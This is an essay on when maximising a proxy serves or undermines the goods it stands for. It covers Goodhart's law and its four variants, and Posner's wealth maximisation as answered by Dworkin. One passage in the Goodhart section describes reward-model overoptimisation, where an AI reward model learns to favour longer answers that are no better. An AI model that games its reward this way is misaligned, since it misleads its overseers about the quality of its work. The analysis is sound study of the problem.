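# Maximising a proxy for the things we value: when it serves them and when it undermines them

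## Means, ends and proxies

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or pursue in place of the goods they care about. A university department, for example, cares about good research but has no direct way to measure its quality, so it counts published papers. Similarly, schools use test scores, people who want to be healthy count their steps, and governments that want their citizens to live well track national income. The goods that a proxy stands in for are its target goods.

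In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes how the department's push for more papers at first improves its research. But the staff have limited time, and past some point they produce more papers by giving up qualities the count doesn't measure, such as originality and significance. They publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Neth calls this outcome proxy failure, meaning that pushing a proxy up eventually makes things worse by the standard of the target goods.

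The department may still have been right to count. When the real goal is too complicated to measure, a rough count may lead to better decisions than no measure at all. When should we maximise a quantity that matters only for the sake of other goods, and when will maximising it damage those goods?

### Final and instrumental value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains what it is to matter "for the sake of" something else by repeatedly asking why a thing is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good. That thing has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. The earlier things in the chain have instrumental value, which means they are valuable because they help bring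 about something else of value. People can disagree about whether a published paper ultimately matters for the sake of knowledge, cures or the pleasure of understanding, but few would say the paper itself has final value.

Philosophers long treated "valuable for its own sake" and "valuable in virtue of its own nature" as the same idea, and called both "intrinsic value". Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) separates them. One distinction is between ends and means, and the other is between sources of value. In Korsgaard's usage, a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, and extrinsic value if its value depends on the thing's relations to the rest of the world.

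Korsgaard holds that the two distinctions can cross, so that a thing can be valued for its own sake even though its value depends on something else. People who want a mink coat would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they seem to want the coat for its own sake. Yet nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that the world is richer for the pen's existence, though the pen would probably have no such value without its history. *A Distinction in Value* (1999), by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, states the general thesis that some final values are not intrinsic.

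Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, thinks the famous examples fail. Tucker argues that if Lincoln's pen has final value, this is because it was useful, and it was useful because the end of slavery was valuable. The pen's value therefore derives from the value of something else, which final value is not supposed to do. Tucker would call it sentimental value instead. The dispute depends on whether the pen is valuable because emancipation was valuable or merely because the pen served it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the second possibility open. Tucker tests a similar case, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, by supposing that Diana had been a villain. The dress would then not have the value it has. The test seems to work on the pen too. If Lincoln had used it to extend slavery, few people would say that its survival enriched the world, so Tucker looks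 right about these examples at least.

A useful proxy may also have final value, but people wanting it for its own sake does not prove that it does. If a department comes to cherish its publication count, for example, that does not make the count more valuable.

Something has instrumental value because of the value of what it leads to. A paper that leads to a better treatment is worth something because the treatment is, and if the treatment turns out to be useless, the paper loses that part of its worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on up to Z, which is good for its own sake. All the value in the chain is Z's, so a shorter route from A to Z that skipped some of the steps would lose none of it.

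This is also why it is a mistake to add means and ends together. Suppose the treatment is worth 10 units and the paper is the means to it. Someone who enters 10 for the treatment and another 10 for the paper gets a total of 20. That person must then say that half the value disappears if the researchers take the same treatment straight to the hospitals without publishing, although no patient is any worse off. The sum counts one good twice. (If writing the paper was also a pleasure, the pleasure belongs in the sum on its own account.)

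A means can have bad results as well as good ones. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a means instrumentally good in one respect and bad in another, or to reserve the term for its overall balance of results. A decision about how much of it to produce should depend on the balance, taking into account whatever the effort displaced. This balance can differ from one unit to the next. The first paper on a finding spreads the news of it, but the fifth spreads it very little further and takes months in which its author might have found something else. Each paper adds one to the publication count, even though the value of an additional paper can fall to zero or become negative.

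### Three kinds of proxy

Unlike a means, a proxy does not have to bring about the thing we value. A medical test result indicating that a patient is healthy is good news, but it does not make the patient healthy. Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can relate to the goods it stands for.

A proxy may register only some of the target goods. Suppose a department values the quantity and the originality of its work, and the total value is the sum of the two. It can have 6 of each, or 9 of quantity and 1 of originality. The second option has a higher publication count, 9 against 6, but a lower total value, 10 against 12. Originality is here an uncounted good, a target good that the proxy does not register (called an "unmentioned feature" in the formal literature). The options differ in their mix, meaning how much of each target good they contain and how it is distributed, but the publication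 count measures only quantity.

A proxy may instead include every target good but give them the wrong weights. Neth's formula for the true value is αx + βy, where x and y are the goods and α and β measure their importance. Someone who has no idea what α and β are may use x + y. Suppose x is research, y is teaching, and research matters three times as much (α = 3, β = 1). A candidate who scores 4 for research and 2 for teaching has a true value of 14, and one who scores 2 and 5 has a true value of 11. But the weaker candidate has the higher unweighted sum, 7 to 6.

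A proxy may also measure none of the target goods and only be correlated with them. A doctor who cares only whether an infection has cleared may go by the patient's temperature. The temperature usually falls as the infection clears, but aspirin will lower it without treating the infection.

Different kinds of proxy mislead in different ways. A proxy that measures all the goods but weights them wrongly still rises when one good improves and none gets worse. If a proxy measures only some of the goods, improving one it leaves out does not change it. Whether people then sacrifice that good depends on how much of one good they must give up to get more of another, and on where they start. A proxy that is only correlated with the goods can rise while every one of them stays the same or declines. The same quantity can also be a different kind of proxy for different people. Wealth measures one of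 the target goods for someone who thinks being richer is part of living well, but none of them for someone who wants it only for what it buys.

### Goodhart's law

A correlated proxy relies on an observed regularity, and in the 1970s central bankers saw several such regularities break down. They wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. The quantity of money looked manageable, and in past data it was related to total money incomes and so to prices. It can be defined in several ways, and each country chose the definition that had so far shown the most stable relation to incomes.

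By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England at the time, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway. But he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he offered this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control things. He describes it as "a humorous, throwaway line", with some limited observation behind it and no deeper analysis, but others took it seriously. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

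The British evidence for Goodhart's law is weaker than the law's fame suggests. The Bank of England's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974) compared the forecasts of its equations with what happened between 1971 and early 1974. Narrow money, roughly cash and current accounts, mostly behaved as predicted. Total broad money, which adds interest-bearing deposits, persistently grew faster than predicted. The Bank attributed this to a 1971 reform that changed how banks competed and lent. *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* adds that the Bank and the Treasury had been following unpublished money-supply objectives since 1971, and that the money supply nevertheless grew at an unprecedented rate in 1972 and 1973. Banks and companies can hardly have been responding to a target that had not been announced, so the reform looks like a better explanation than targeting for why the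 equations failed to predict broad money.

Goodhart's own account allows for both. People adjust their behaviour when the authorities change their methods of control, which is also the core of the Lucas critique in economics. Goodhart adds that authorities that have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may ignore others' manipulation of the figures.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

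In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four processes that the law covers: selection on noise (which they call regressional), extreme values (extremal), mistaken causation (causal) and gaming (adversarial). In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold is a simple form of optimisation pressure, which means how hard and how far someone pushes a proxy upwards.

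**Selection on noise.** Suppose a hiring committee sees a score that equals merit plus random noise. Merit and noise are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and the noise averages zero. If a candidate scores 10 points above average, the committee should expect their merit to be 5 points above average, because on average half of the difference is noise.

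Merit and noise enter the score in exactly the same way, so nothing in the score favours one over the other as the source of the extra 10 points. The best estimate gives 5 to each. More generally,

expected merit above average = (score above average) × V_m / (V_m + V_n),

where V_m is the variance of merit and V_n the variance of the noise. With equal variances the fraction is one half. If the noise had four times the variance of merit, the same candidate would be only 2 points above average in expectation.

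The estimate is uncertain. If merit has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 24% of the candidates who score 10 points above average have below-average merit. A candidate with that score is better than one with an average score about 69% of the time.

The committee will therefore be disappointed in the people it hires, but it was not wrong to hire them, so this falls short of proxy failure. A candidate who scores 20 has an expected merit of 10, a candidate who scores 10 has an expected merit of 5, and the highest score is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Its solution is to "just use Bayes", which means discounting the score by the right fraction, as the formula does. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* goes further and suggests that the law should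 be about things going unexpectedly wrong, which would leave out errors nobody could have avoided. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, count this form as the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact metric.

The comfortable result depends on the bell curve, however. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur (the tails of the error). Suppose, for example, that merit has a standard deviation of 10 as before, and that the score is accurate except that a clerical slip adds 100 points for one candidate in a thousand. The variance of this noise is only a tenth of the variance of merit. If the committee takes everyone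 who scores more than 20 points above average, their merit averages about 23 points above. If it raises the bar to 60, almost everyone it takes is there because of a clerical slip, and their merit is average.

**Extreme values.** A relation that holds over the ordinary range may not hold beyond it. Suppose the research value of writing p papers a year is p − p²/40. Among people who write between one and four papers, the squared term makes little difference. Four papers are worth 3.6 units, so "a paper is worth nearly one unit" summarises the data well. But the value peaks at 20 papers and falls back to zero at 40. A department that relied on the summary and kept pushing for more papers would eventually pass the peak, after which each extra paper reduces the total value.

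Manheim and Garrabrant call this an insufficient model. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relation between the proxy and the goal is itself different at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the relation between recorded speed and damage changes at the readings that matter most. When this happens, optimising harder for the proxy can do real harm. *Embedded Agency* likens selection on noise to interpolation and a change of regime to extrapolation. It judges the problem at extreme values harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp and nothing in the ordinary range gives warning of it.

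**Mistaken causation.** So far the committee has only chosen among existing cases. Another problem arises when it intervenes to raise the metric. A department might notice that its best researchers give many conference talks, and pay everyone to give more. But those researchers gave talks because they had results to present, so the payments would produce more talks without producing more results.

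Even a regulator who understands the causes perfectly can face this problem, because the regulator's action may change the relation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner places windmills according to a model of wind speeds, but enough windmills in one area slow the wind, and the model no longer holds there. Similarly, a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking technique raises their marks on two different tests, and the marks on one then predict the marks on the other less well.

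Mistaken causation is sometimes hard to distinguish from noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is about reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings and then used to train an AI system. It supposes that long answers tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model might then learn to favour length, and selecting the answers it rates highest would yield longer answers that are no better. The paper classes this as mistaken causation but expects it to look just like selection on noise in its experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call it causal, since choosing among answers is not an intervention.

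**Gaming.** The last mechanism needs a second party with its own goals. The stock example, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to kill them and collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes. Until the authorities paid for dead cobras, each one had been a fair sign that there was one snake fewer. Campbell's law, which arguably came before Goodhart's, is the similar claim that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

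An agent can game a proxy without faking or manufacturing anything. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent who selects first, knowing how the regulator will select afterwards. For example, a supervisor who wants friends hired, and knows that the committee relies on a noisy score, can put forward only the friends whose scores make them look better than they are. Every score is genuine, but friendship with the supervisor is now related to the score among the people hired, although the two are unrelated in the whole pool of candidates.

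## Wealth as the goal of judges: is more wealth better in itself?

Maximising wealth can fail as a proxy only if wealth stands in for something else. If wealth were valuable in itself, a judge who increased it would be increasing one of the things that matter, and if nothing else were valuable in itself, the judge could safely increase it without limit. Richard Posner, then a law professor in Chicago and later a federal appeals judge, came close to this view in *Utilitarianism, Economics and Legal Theory* (1979). He was writing about the common law, the rules that judges make by deciding cases. Posner thought that in hard cases, which the existing rules do not settle, judges should choose the decision that makes society wealthiest, and that they had mostly been doing so already.

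Posner offered wealth as a replacement for happiness. Many people took the economic analysis of law for a branch of utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much happiness they produce. Posner objected that nobody had found a way to measure and compare people's happiness in the two centuries since Jeremy Bentham proposed to calculate it. He also thought that consistent utilitarians had to accept monstrous conclusions, such as rating a man who enjoys pulling the wings off flies above a man who gets less enjoyment from feeding pigeons. Posner believed that what people are willing to pay, which seemed easier to find out, gave legal theory a firmer basis.

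### What counts as wealth

Wealth in Posner's sense is the value of everything in society, in dollars or their equivalent. Something people own is valued at the least they would accept for it, and something they don't own at the most they would pay for it. If a family would not sell its house for less than $300,000, the house adds $300,000 to society's wealth, even if similar houses sell for $250,000. If a car's owner would accept as little as $8,000 for it and a buyer would pay up to $10,000, selling the car to that buyer raises wealth by $2,000. The price determines how they split the gain but doesn't change its size, because a dollar counts the same whoever has it.

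Wealth in this sense includes things that national income leaves out, such as raising children and playing bridge with friends, which people could put a price on even though no money changes hands. But it counts only the preferences people can back with money or something they could exchange for it, so a sick person with no means of paying for a medicine adds nothing to its value by needing it.

When people trade voluntarily, a judge can be confident that wealth has gone up. In Posner's example, someone buys a bag of oranges for $5, so the bag must be worth more than $5 to the buyer and less than $5 to the seller. If that person instead crushes the oranges by accident, a court has to estimate what they were worth to their owner, how likely the accident was, and how much the person who crushed them gained by hurrying. Posner admits that such estimates are less accurate than market prices.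 He would use them only where transaction costs, the costs of finding each other and reaching a deal, rule out a real market, as they do with most accidents.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who became Posner's main critic on this subject, explains the method in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) with a dispute that resembles a real English case of 1879. A candymaker's noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door, and no court has yet decided whether the doctor has a right to quiet or the candymaker a right to make noise. The candymaker loses $10 if the machine stops, and the doctor loses $9 if it runs.

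The economist Ronald Coase had argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the machine would run whichever way the court decided. A doctor with a right to quiet would sell it for something over $9, and the candymaker would pay anything under $10. But if bargaining costs more than the $1 they would gain between them, they won't make the deal, and the machine stays off. The judge should therefore give the right directly to the candymaker, who would have bought it, an approach Posner calls mimicking the market.

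But the judge copies only part of what the market would have done. In a real bargain, the doctor would have ended up with a little more than $9 and the candymaker with a little less than $1. After the judge's decision, the candymaker has $10 and the doctor has nothing. Wealth is still higher than with the machine off, when the doctor would have $9 and the candymaker nothing.

Economists' usual idea of efficiency would not help here. A situation is Pareto-efficient if no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Either ruling would hurt one of the two neighbours and lead to a Pareto-efficient situation, so the standard does not favour either ruling. Dworkin grants that wealth is a more practical standard, because it usually gives the judge an answer, but he asks why anyone should care about that answer.

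### Derek's book

One possible reason to make wealth the goal of judges is that wealth is a component of value, so that a society with more of it is to that extent better. On an extreme version of this claim, wealth is the only thing that makes one society better than another. On a moderate version, it is one component among several, and losses in the others can outweigh a gain in wealth. Dworkin doubts that anyone holds either version on reflection, but he finds passages in Posner that seem to assume one. For example, Posner had written that few people regard wealth as the supreme social value but few think it trivial, and that it is sometimes the only value at stake.

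Dworkin tests both versions with one story. Derek has a book he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without compensating him and gives it to Amartya, which costs less than the two would have spent on haggling. Society's wealth has risen by up to $1, and Dworkin asks whether anything is better as a result.

Dworkin is asking whether the increase in wealth is a gain at all, which is a separate question from whether the tyrant acted rightly or whether the gain makes up for the injustice to Derek. Someone who believes that wealth is even one component of value has to say that it is a gain. Dworkin thinks it is not, and expects most people to agree.

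Posner prefers voluntary sales to forced transfers because a sale is good evidence of who values a thing more. That reason doesn't apply in the story, where everyone already knows who does. Making Amartya pay wouldn't increase wealth, since it would only move dollars from one person to another. Dworkin also gives a version closer to what courts do. A public body needs a piece of land, and a court orders the owner to hand it over without payment, because working out the right payment would cost more than it was worth.

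Another objection is that theft lowers wealth in the long run. If tyrants could take books whenever someone else would pay more, people would have less reason to acquire or look after things, so a judge who wanted to maximise wealth would give Derek a firm right to his book. Dworkin accepts that this might be so, but it only supports a rule against taking books, and he asked whether this particular transfer improves anything. If Amartya enjoys the book more than Derek did, a utilitarian would say that the transfer taken by itself is an improvement, but that we should forbid it because of what would follow from allowing it. The utilitarian thereby admits that the rule sacrifices some happiness in this case, and that the tyrant should go ahead if he could do it without the bad consequences. Someone who thinks wealth is a component of value must make the same admissions about wealth, even if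 the rule increases wealth in the long run.

Some readers may still feel that the book is in better hands with Amartya. Dworkin suspects they are assuming that someone who would pay $3 for the book must want it more than someone who would sell it for $2. They would then be valuing Amartya's extra happiness. To remove that assumption, Dworkin supposes that Derek is poor, sick and miserable, and that the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and contented, and would spend $3 on the off chance that he reads it some day. The transfer now sharply reduces total happiness, but wealth rises exactly as before. Dworkin thinks the fact that Amartya would pay more for the book matters no more, morally, than the fact that his name comes first in the alphabet.

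Dworkin makes the same argument about a single life. Suppose someone must choose between a life that will make them richer and one that will make them happier, or more successful by their own standards. Choosing the richer life would be irrational. More importantly, someone who chose the happier life would not be giving up anything of value that they had to weigh against the happiness, because money is useful for living well and they would live better with less of it.

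Someone could accept the intuition behind this story and still try to defend the claim that more wealth is better in itself. Korsgaard's distinction leaves room for things that are valuable for their own sake, but only under certain conditions. Perhaps gains in wealth have final value only when everyone involved has agreed to them. That would explain why the tyrant improves nothing, but it would not help Posner. His proposal is mainly about cases where the parties could not make a deal, so it has to count gains that nobody agreed to. The doctor, for example, did not agree to the noise. He is in much the same position as Derek, because the court gave something to a neighbour who would pay more for it and left the doctor with nothing.

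### The reply from monopoly

Posner answered his critics in *The Value of Wealth* (1980) and returned to the subject in *Wealth Maximization Revisited* (1985). One of his replies was that people who condemn monopoly already treat wealth as a value. Suppose a medicine costs $10 to make and a monopolist charges $50. A patient who would have paid $30 goes without it, and society is $20 less wealthy than it could have been. Patients who buy it may pay $40 more than they would in a competitive market, but that money goes to the monopolist, and the transfer doesn't change total wealth. When economists call monopoly wasteful, they mean the lost $20. That looks like a complaint about lost wealth, and hardly anyone thinks it absurd.

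But a simpler explanation for the complaint is that the patient who goes without medicine is worse off and nobody benefits from the lost sale. People who care only about patients would object just as strongly. To find out whether the lost wealth matters in itself, we would have to remove the harm, as Dworkin did with Derek. Suppose the monopolist sells ornaments, and the customer who didn't buy one would have put it in a drawer and forgotten it. Wealth is still $20 lower than it might have been, but it is hard to see who has lost anything. Posner's reply shows that lost wealth is often a sign of something bad, which Dworkin had not denied.

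Some economists also criticise the measure behind this reply, which is surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what things cost to make. The $20 is part of that surplus. Glick and Lozada, two economists at the University of Utah, argue that most law-and-economics scholars say they rely on a test from the economists Kaldor and Hicks but actually use the older idea of surplus. Roughly, a change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers. Glick and Lozada think this test is full of logical and ethical faults, and that surplus is an even worse measure.

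### Trading justice against wealth

The moderate version of the claim underlies a common way of talking about policy. Guido Calabresi, another founder of the economic analysis of law, began *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by giving accident law two goals that can conflict, justice and the reduction of costs. Teachers draw the same idea as a graph, with justice on one axis, wealth on the other, and curves joining the combinations that are supposed to be equally good. Dworkin asks whose preferences these curves represent.

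Individuals choosing a society to live in might trade some justice for wealth, as people sometimes do to make themselves richer. But they want wealth of their own, so someone who knows what position they will have in each society has no reason to care about its total wealth. Someone who doesn't know their position might care about the total a little, as a guide to their chances. Dworkin thinks it would still be a poor guide, because a dollar matters more to poorer people. A person choosing without that knowledge would pay more attention to how the poorest fare.

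The curves might instead show which society is morally best. But then wealth would need some moral importance of its own to belong on the second axis, and the story of Derek was meant to show that it has none. Dworkin considers a third possibility, that society as a whole makes the choice as if it were one person. He dismisses this as absurd and adds that it would leave no place for justice, which concerns relations between people. A single person can spread pleasures more or less evenly over a lifetime without being just or unjust.

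Dworkin concludes that if wealth is only a means to justice, talk of trading one against the other is confused, because it makes no sense to be indifferent between combinations of a means and the end it serves. It would be like a patient accepting slightly worse health in return for more medicine. The mistake is similar to the double counting that results from adding means and ends together. Someone who talks of such a trade may really believe that aiming at wealth is the best way to reach justice, but that belief treats wealth as a means and involves no trade.

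In *An Exchange* (1980), an open letter to Dworkin, Calabresi wrote that he had never meant the passage in his book to call for trading justice against lower costs. The trade he had in mind is between how much wealth there is and how it is distributed, both of which contribute to a just society. Suppose a government can choose between a policy that leaves two groups with $50 each and one that leaves them with $90 and $30. The second policy produces $20 more in total but divides the money less equally. A person can weigh the larger total against the more equal division without supposing that either is good in itself.

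This meets Dworkin's objection about trade-offs by giving up the claim that wealth is a component of value. It also suggests that the objection applies to fewer trade-offs than it seems to. Dworkin is right that nobody should trade a means against the end it serves, but it is sensible to trade a means against a different end. A town can ask how much quiet to give up for a faster road, although the road is only a means of getting about. If wealth is a means to welfare, and welfare is different from justice, then "justice against wealth" can be shorthand for justice against welfare. The shorthand works as long as more wealth brings more welfare. In Derek's case it would mislead badly, because wealth and welfare move in opposite directions.

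### What people can pay depends on what they own

Dworkin's other main objection would apply even if more wealth were always better. Judges are supposed to use wealth to decide who should have which rights. But what people will pay for a right depends on how rich they are, and how rich they are depends partly on which rights they already have. So to work out who would pay most, a judge has to start with some assumption about who has which rights, which is what the calculation was meant to decide.

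The circle comes from the two prices in Posner's definition. People often demand more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Dworkin's example is a ticket to Wimbledon. Someone who wins the chance to buy one for £5 in the annual lottery might refuse to sell it for £50, but would not have paid £20 for it if he had lost. Now suppose the doctor would pay at most $9 for quiet, but would demand $12 to give it up if he had a right to it. The candymaker values the noise at $10 either way. If the doctor starts with the right, he will keep it, because the candymaker won't pay $12. If the candymaker starts with it, he will keep it, because the doctor won't pay $10. A judge who tries to mimic the market will therefore find that it would leave the right with whichever of them started with it.

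Dworkin suggests fixing this by counting a transfer as a gain only if it raises wealth at both prices. If a transfer raises wealth at one price but not the other, the standard can't determine whether it is a gain. He doesn't think this matters much as long as such cases are rare.

They are not rare among the rights that matter most, as Dworkin shows with Agatha, a novelist. Suppose, to put figures on her case, that her books would earn $100,000 a year for anyone who could make her write full time. If Agatha owns her labour, she might want $150,000 a year to let someone else control her working life. Nobody will pay that, so she stays free. But if the law starts by making her a slave, her master values her labour at $100,000 a year and she has nothing to offer him. She could try to borrow the money to buy her freedom, but she could repay it only by writing the same books for the same long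 hours, so she still could not choose her own work. Whether the market leaves her free therefore depends on whether the law made her free at the start.

Posner had noticed the problem himself. His 1979 article says that a slave may be unable to buy freedom, while the same person, if free, might refuse any price the would-be master could pay. He describes both outcomes as efficient. He thought the problem was limited, because a right that is a small part of what its owner has will end up with the same person whoever holds it first. That is a good answer for many disputes between businesses, and with the original figures it settles the case of the doctor and the candymaker. But people's own labour is usually the most valuable thing they have, so his answer doesn't cover the right to it, which nearly everyone would consider their most important right.

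Posner also replies that judges need not take the starting rights as given. In his view, they can maximise wealth by giving each right to whoever is likely to value it most, so the theory can produce the starting rights as well as regulate their exchange. But to decide who values Agatha's labour most, a judge has to use either the $150,000 she would demand if free or the nothing she could pay if enslaved, and the goal of maximising wealth gives no basis for choosing between them.

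Posner could insist on using the price that the owner would demand, since his definition values things that way once someone owns them. Freedom would then be worth more, at $150,000 to $100,000. But a master who enjoyed power enough to refuse any offer under $200,000 would reverse that result. And if the law changed who owned everyone's labour, it would also change who could afford what, and therefore the prices of houses, food and everything else in the total. The judge would therefore be comparing two dollar totals that no longer measured the same thing.

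The remaining reply is that slavery is inefficient. Free people have more reason to work well and can move to the work they do best, while masters must spend money on guards and overseers. If so, a society of free workers will produce more than a society of slaves, and a judge who wants to maximise wealth has a reason to forbid slavery wherever people start. This reply avoids the circularity if the difference in output is large enough to hold at any plausible set of prices. But it does not help Agatha if she is an exception. She may well be one, since if she were free she might prefer to write less or to do something that pays worse.

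The reply also makes Agatha's freedom depend on whether slavery lowers wealth. Posner had himself complained that utilitarians base the most important rights on a hunch that those rights make people happier, so a consistent utilitarian would have to support tyranny if it turned out to increase happiness. A judge who forbids slavery because it lowers wealth would likewise have to allow it if overseers became cheap enough. Most people think Agatha should be free even if enslaving her would increase wealth, so wealth cannot be their reason.

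## Wealth as a means to several goods at once

Someone who doesn't value wealth for its own sake can still want judges to maximise it. More wealth might reduce poverty, increase happiness or make society fairer, and judges might promote these goods more by pursuing wealth than by pursuing them directly. Whether that is true depends on how wealth helps and which goods we want from it.

### Cause, ingredient and false target

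Dworkin distinguishes three ways in which wealth could serve other goods. It could be a cause of them. If rulings that favour factories lead the factories to hire more people, for example, poverty falls without anyone having to plan it. Wealth could also be an ingredient, which somebody has to use before it improves anything. A government with an extra billion dollars can reduce poverty, but it has to spend the money on the poor to do so. Or wealth could be a false target, something judges aim at because they will get closer to the real goal that way. Judges might guess badly at what would make people happy, for example, and increase happiness more reliably by trying to increase wealth.

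These ideas rest on different facts. Wealth does not cause poverty to fall if all the gains go to people who are already rich. As an ingredient, it does no good if the legislature never uses it. A false target makes sense only if judges are bad at aiming at the real one, which depends more on the judges than on the economy.

Any of the three can support a weak or a strong instrumental claim. The weak claim is that raising wealth sometimes yields more of the goods we want, which hardly anyone denies. The strong claim is that always maximising wealth in some class of decisions yields more of those goods than judging case by case.

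Only the strong claim gives judges a reason to maximise wealth in every case. Suppose a court hears 100 cases, and the ruling that maximises wealth is also the better ruling, all things considered, in 80 of them. The weak claim is then true, but a judge who could recognise the other 20 cases ought to decide them differently.

The strong claim could still be true, because judges make mistakes when they look for exceptions. Suppose they spot 15 of the 20 exceptions but mistake 25 ordinary cases for exceptions. They decide 70 cases correctly (15 exceptions and 55 ordinary cases), whereas a judge who always maximised wealth would get 80 right. If they mistook only 5 ordinary cases for exceptions, they would get 90 right and should judge case by case. This comparison treats every mistake as equally bad. If the 20 exceptions include cases where people lose their homes or their freedom, a judge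 might accept many small mistakes to get those right.

### Naming the goods

For evidence to support or refute the strong claim, its defender has to specify the target goods separately from wealth. Counting correct rulings, for example, requires first saying what makes a ruling correct. If a just distribution were defined as whatever distribution results from maximising wealth, the strong claim would be true by definition and would give nobody a reason to maximise anything.

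Posner had made this difficult for himself by rejecting the usual goals of maximising happiness, making people equal, and making the worst-off people as well off as possible. Dworkin therefore considers, on Posner's behalf, whether a society that maximises wealth might reward people according to their merits better than other societies do.

Dworkin's counterexample is Ted Williams, a great baseball hitter. If a list of merits leaves out the ability to hit a curveball, then the market failed to reward merit when it paid Williams more than people who had far more of the merits on the list. If the list includes that ability, then the market fails to reward merit wherever people don't play baseball. The defender could say that merit is whatever the market rewards, but that again makes the claim true by definition.

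The argument shows that markets don't reliably reward any fixed list of merits, but this does not refute the strong claim, which requires only that markets do so better than the alternatives. One overpaid hitter would not matter much if markets rewarded hard work better than every other system. The example does show that technology, taste and luck strongly influence who gets rewarded, so a defender of wealth would need evidence about many people and several systems.

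Posner also suggested that pursuing wealth makes people useful to each other, since sellers can get rich only by providing something that buyers want. Dworkin replies that an action deserves moral credit for its intention, and these sellers intend to benefit themselves. The better they are at benefiting themselves, the less they leave for anyone else. A shopkeeper who charged each customer the most they would pay would leave them no better off than if they had bought nothing. Dworkin's reply refutes the idea that markets make people virtuous, but selfish actions can still have good results for other people, which he goes on to consider.

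### The argument about the mix

Most people's idea of a fair society includes several goods. They might want fairly high average welfare, not too much inequality, and incomes that bear some relation to how hard people work or how much they produce. They may have no formula for combining the three, but think they would recognise a good combination if they saw one. Can a defender of wealth make the strong claim about a mix like this?

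Dworkin asks us to compare a society that only maximises wealth with one that makes a small exception, such as a modest redistribution that slightly reduces total wealth. The following numbers are invented. Welfare runs from 0 to 100. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Reward for merit is measured by the correlation between effort and income.

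| Policy | Average welfare | Inequality | Reward for merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise wealth only | 70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Add a small redistribution | 69 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Add a larger redistribution | 67 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The defender has to believe that the mix in the top row is the best of these, and better than every nearby mix that a less single-minded policy would produce. Beating a society that cares only about equality or only about merit isn't enough, because a person can dislike both extremes and still prefer 69, 0.38 and 0.49 to 70, 0.40 and 0.50.

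Suppose the defender holds that one point of welfare and 0.01 of reward for merit are worth more than a 0.02 reduction in inequality. The defender must also believe that maximising wealth will produce the figures in the top row, but nobody can forecast them that precisely. Technology, tastes and luck all affect the outcome, so maximising wealth might lead to an average welfare anywhere from 60 to 80 and a Gini coefficient anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45. The forecasts for the small redistribution would be almost as wide and would mostly overlap with these.

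Dworkin concludes that the strong claim is not believable. It requires a particular mix of goods that is morally better than similar mixes and also more likely to result from maximising wealth than from one of the compromises. He thinks there is no such mix at this level of detail. A utilitarian who defends maximising wealth is in a better position, because a utilitarian can at least say what wealth is meant to maximise.

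He also suspects that defenders of wealth believe the distributions their rules produce are made just by the fact that the rules maximised wealth. Similarly, someone who cares about equality may accept whatever two equals agree on in a bargain because the bargain was fair, not because equality required that exact result. If he is right, defenders of wealth are back to valuing it for its own sake, and no fact about the consequences can support that position.

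### Whom the argument defeats

Dworkin's argument relies heavily on the fact that nobody can predict the mix, but people can sometimes predict the difference between two outcomes without being able to predict either one. You can know that another book will make a suitcase heavier without knowing what the suitcase weighs. An economist who can't forecast the Gini coefficient to within 0.05 may still be able to predict that a particular benefit will lower it by about 0.02 and reduce welfare by about one point. Anyone who knows how much welfare they would give up for that much equality can then decide whether the benefit is worth having.

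This weakens the argument but does little to support maximising wealth. If we can predict and weigh the effects of a small redistribution, we can judge each redistribution separately, which maximising wealth was meant to make unnecessary. Some of Dworkin's uncertainty also remains, because how much welfare people would give up may depend on where they start. A 0.02 reduction in inequality might be worth a point of welfare in a very unequal society but not in a fairly equal one, and nobody knows in advance which kind of society the policy will produce.

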